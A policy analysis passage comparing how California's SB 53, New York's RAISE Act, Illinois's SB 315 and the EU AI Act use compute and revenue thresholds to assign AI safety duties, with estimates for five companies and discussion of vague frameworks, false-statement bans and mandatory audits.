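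Nobody can measure a risk of 0.02% accurately, so a workable limit would probably depend on capabilities instead. OpenAI now proposes shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

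Companies could also report their risks to a public body that calculates the combined risk. That body would need to know which risks were separate accidents and which came from attackers who could switch between models, since the same twenty estimates could mean a combined risk of 9.5% in the first case or 0.5% in the second. Anthropic's promised comparisons with competitors are a start, but they are limited to what Anthropic knows about those companies.

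Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate, without giving smaller developers unnecessary work. A follower might then have to submit only a few benchmark scores, a description of its safeguards and a statement of whether anyone can download the model. The public body could ask for more if the model was strong in a dangerous area or its safeguards were among the weakest available.

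## Laws that set duties by compute and revenue

Laws in California, New York and Illinois base an AI developer's safety duties on how much computation it used to train a model and how much revenue it earns. EU law starts from computation alone. Developers below these thresholds have few or no duties under these laws, so one that trails the leading companies can have a light safety framework, or none, without breaking them.

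### California's two tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

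| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
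| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, can owe up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights.

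The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company can leave out the risk from information that people could find elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A company therefore can't use a rival's equally dangerous chatbot as a reason to exclude a risk, which makes the law stricter on this point than the marginal risk clauses that some companies have written for themselves.

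The legislature said it set the thresholds where it did to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also found that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Like many companies' deferred commitments, this one has no measurable condition for when to act. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

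### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York first passed a much tougher law, then replaced it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that its duties weren't specific enough. She signed amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement text, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), uses California's two tests and drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum penalties fell by 90%.

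Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which copies California's tests and most of its duties but adds a yearly independent audit.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The company can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities justify it. California's law doesn't allow evidence about a particular model to override its compute threshold.

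| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, as a presumption |
| Revenue line for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | Through the voluntary Code of Practice |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

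A company can't avoid the American laws by having its headquarters abroad. Crowell & Moring interprets them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Federal law could override them. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the order "outrageous" in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

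### Five companies under the California tests

A developer knows how much computation it used to train a model, but outsiders often have to estimate it. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses on each token by the number of tokens in the training text, then by six.

Amazon is far above the revenue threshold, so a single model above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations would make it a large frontier developer. Its open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. If Ergo used all of them on every token, it would cross the compute threshold after training on about 15 trillion tokens, which is a plausible amount of text. But many large models use only a small share of their parameters on each token. If Ergo used 50 billion, it would need about 333 trillion tokens. Ergo's size alone therefore doesn't show whether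 Amazon is a frontier developer.

xAI is the clearest case. It says its December 2025 framework complies with the California law, so it evidently expects the law to apply. Its own sales hardly matter, because the revenue test counts companies under common control. Elon Musk also controls SpaceX, which earns billions of dollars a year.

Cohere is probably below the compute threshold. Cohere says its strongest open model, Command A+, can run on two NVIDIA H100 chips, which together hold 160 gigabytes. Even if each parameter were compressed to half a byte, the chips could hold at most 320 billion parameters. A model of that size would have to train on about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, which is more than most developers have reported using. Cohere's revenue would matter only if the company trained a much larger model. If Cohere crossed both the compute and revenue thresholds,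 it would have to describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, which its current framework doesn't do.

Magic could cross the compute threshold of 10^26 calculations without coming near the revenue threshold of $500 million. In August 2024 it had about 8,000 H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 calculations a second. If training achieved 40% of that speed, Magic would reach 10^26 calculations in about a year. It has raised $768 million, but investment isn't revenue, and a company with no broadly released model is unlikely to have made $500 million in sales.

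| Company | Over 10^26? | Over $500 million? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Unclear | Yes | Large frontier developer if any model is over the line |
| xAI | Very probably | Yes, with affiliates | Large frontier developer |
| Cohere | Probably not | Unclear | Probably outside the law |
| Mistral | Unclear | Unclear | Could be outside the law or in either class |
| Magic | Possibly | Very probably not | Frontier developer at most |

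The thresholds matter most for Mistral. If it exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds, the law requires it to publish the kind of framework that it promised in Seoul and failed to deliver. If it exceeds only the compute threshold, it has to publish little more than a contact address and a description of each new model.

### What the two measures miss

A compute threshold is easy to write into a law, but developers behind the frontier need less compute every year to match earlier models. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations by a common estimate. Z.ai's stronger GLM-4.7 took a fifth of that, or about 4 × 10^24, according to Epoch AI's comparison. That is below the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's, which is 10^26. Z.ai could have used 20 times as much compute for GLM-5.3, the model that built working attacks on Firefox, and still have stayed below California's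 threshold.

Distillation makes the problem worse, because SB 53 doesn't require a follower to count the computation that went into the stronger model. The original RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. But its duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small follower with one cheap distilled model would still have been exempt. The replacement dropped the distillation clause.

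Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that a model's abilities increasingly depend on how much computation it uses to answer a question, after training has finished. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding in 2024, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. They also point out that companies and regulators could disagree about whether the training total includes work repeated after a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or the computation another model uses to write the training data.

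The compute threshold will also cover more and more models that nobody considers dangerous. As chips get cheaper, an ordinary model built for business use may exceed 10^26 operations, while the leading models use far more. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would spread a regulator's few experts too thinly.

Revenue thresholds instead account for a company's ability to pay, which revenue measures fairly well. If a full framework and the staff to run it cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 25% for one that earns $20 million. Exempting the smaller company may save it from failure, and the public loses nothing if its models are harmless.

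Low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer. Revenue is an especially poor measure of the risk from an open-weight developer, which can distribute a model to millions of people without selling anything. Revenue figures also go out of date quickly in a fast-growing market. A company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 wouldn't count as large until January 2028.

### Regulating companies instead of models

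Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have the law regulate large AI developers as organisations, as American law already does with banks and insurers. The rules would apply to any company that spent at least a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. They would cover the company's activities as a whole, including how it guards its research secrets and whether a dishonest employee could sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect five to ten companies in the United States to be covered.

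The strongest argument for regulating whole companies is that nobody yet knows which model properties are dangerous. A regulator that oversees the whole company can learn about a new danger before anyone has written a test for it. This approach also removes the incentive to keep a model just under a threshold.

SB 53 is a compromise between the two approaches because its tests apply first to the model and then to the size of the company. A spending test would treat some companies quite differently. At a hypothetical $2 per chip per hour, running Magic's 8,000 chips all year would cost about $140 million. A law that applied above $100 million in annual computing costs would therefore cover Magic in full, while SB 53's framework duty would not apply to it.

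A spending test would still miss companies that cheaply build on other developers' models. A company that trained someone else's open-weight model further on virology might spend very little and produce something more dangerous than any of Amazon's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with new risks from the most advanced systems, so this is a limit of their proposal's scope rather than a mistake. The EU's power to designate a model below its compute threshold is more useful for these cases, provided that someone tests the model first.

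In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's policy for years. They want the law to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later rules. That is a good reason to keep reviewing the compute and revenue thresholds, since a law that collects reports only from rich companies with expensive models will produce little evidence about the rest. Several contributors have since joined organisations with an interest in which companies the law covers. One now works for Anthropic, another works for the California office that receives incident reports, and Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI.

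### Claiming to be below the thresholds

California's SB 53 bans false statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, so it would apply to a claim such as "our models do not approach the thresholds" from one of those developers. A company that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier developer, so SB 53 doesn't restrict what it says. The ban also doesn't clearly cover a large company's claim about one of its smaller models. Claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities are most useful for weak models, which are the most likely to be outside the law. Ordinary rules against deceiving customers may still apply.

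A small frontier developer, which Magic might become, has to obey the ban but isn't subject to the $1 million penalty. O'Melveny, a law firm, also describes the civil penalties as applying to large frontier developers. The ban still matters for a small company because the law protects a safety employee who reports a violation to the attorney general.

For a large developer, the result would depend on the evidence it had when it made the claim. Suppose its biology threshold is a doubling of novices' success at a laboratory task, from 20% to 40%. If success rises to 22% in a careful trial of the model without safeguards, the claim is sound. If success rises to 38%, the model is still below the threshold, but saying that it doesn't "approach" the threshold would probably be misleading.

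A company that ran only a written quiz, in which the model refused half the questions, would be in a weaker position. The law excuses a wrong statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The company's leaders might honestly believe the quiz results, but the attorney general could argue that relying on a test that mostly measured refusals was unreasonable. Companies therefore have a reason to elicit their models' full capabilities before making reassuring claims.

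The ban is much weaker if the threshold has no clear meaning. When a company says its model gives less than "significant" help, a prosecutor has to prove what "significant" meant before proving that the model exceeded that level. The claim could still be misleading if the company never set a threshold, but proving that would probably require internal documents or a witness.

The ban may also discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk at all. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that companies will avoid the subject in interviews and posts because silence is safer. This is a fair worry about small frontier developers, whose mandatory reports don't have to mention such risks. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and results, but they can still stop volunteering anything more, such as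 an executive's honest guess about the next model.

### Whether the law rewards vague frameworks

SB 53 makes a large developer's own promises enforceable, which gives the developer a reason to make fewer precise promises. Suppose a company makes twelve precise promises, such as testing every model within 30 days of training, and has an independent 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. It then has a 46% chance of breaking at least one, and its expected penalties are up to $600,000 a year. A rival that makes twelve promises to act "as appropriate" risks almost no penalties, even if it tests less.

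The law requires a framework to describe the company's approach to thresholds, but it doesn't require the thresholds to be measurable. A sentence such as "our experts define thresholds and review them as the science develops" might well be enough. A company can also change its framework, even to weaken one of its own rules that it expects to break, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

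xAI's revisions are at least consistent with this incentive. It kept two numerical limits in the framework that it wrote to comply with SB 53, then dropped both six months later. It may have had other reasons, and a fine of $1 million is a small threat to a company that size. Even for a company with only $500 million in revenue, it is 0.2% of a year's sales. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost more, but that too is easier to avoid with a vague document.

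New York's law does more to discourage vague frameworks. It requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten subjects, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law. The office could use those rules to specify how much detail is enough, although companies might then provide only that much.

The EU's Code of Practice has the best answer. For each systemic risk, a company that signs the Code must define risk tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. If a model can already correct written laboratory procedures as well as a graduate, the company might have to define the next tier as a doubling of novices' success in a real laboratory. The company then has to know in advance what would show that its current safeguards were no longer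 enough.

That requirement would have made Cohere name a capability at which it would do more, and G42 define the higher thresholds it left for later. A company could still set its next tier out of reach, for example at a fiftyfold increase in novices' success, but critics could spot and attack a number that high more easily than a vague phrase with the same effect.

### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The law's ban on false statements starts a year earlier, on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

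The Illinois statute sets audit terms that a company could choose in its own favour in a voluntary compliance review. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

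The auditor mainly checks whether a company complies with the law's framework and disclosure rules, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a company with an unreasonably high threshold for biological risk could pass. The audit could also strengthen the incentive to write vague commitments, since an auditor will look for broken ones every year.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030. The California Assembly chose that date to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The laws should make qualified auditors easier to find if California later requires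 audits. In November, the state proposed further legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check the claims. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, because it gives officials summaries, incident reports and tips from employees but no right to run their own tests on a model. Singer and colleagues therefore advise California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

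The original RAISE Act offered an easier way to check a developer's claim that its model lacked a dangerous capability. It required developers to keep records of their tests and results detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. An evaluator with those records and access to the model could have rerun the biology tests with better prompts or the safeguards off to see whether the model still fell below the threshold. New York dropped the requirement when it adopted California's approach.
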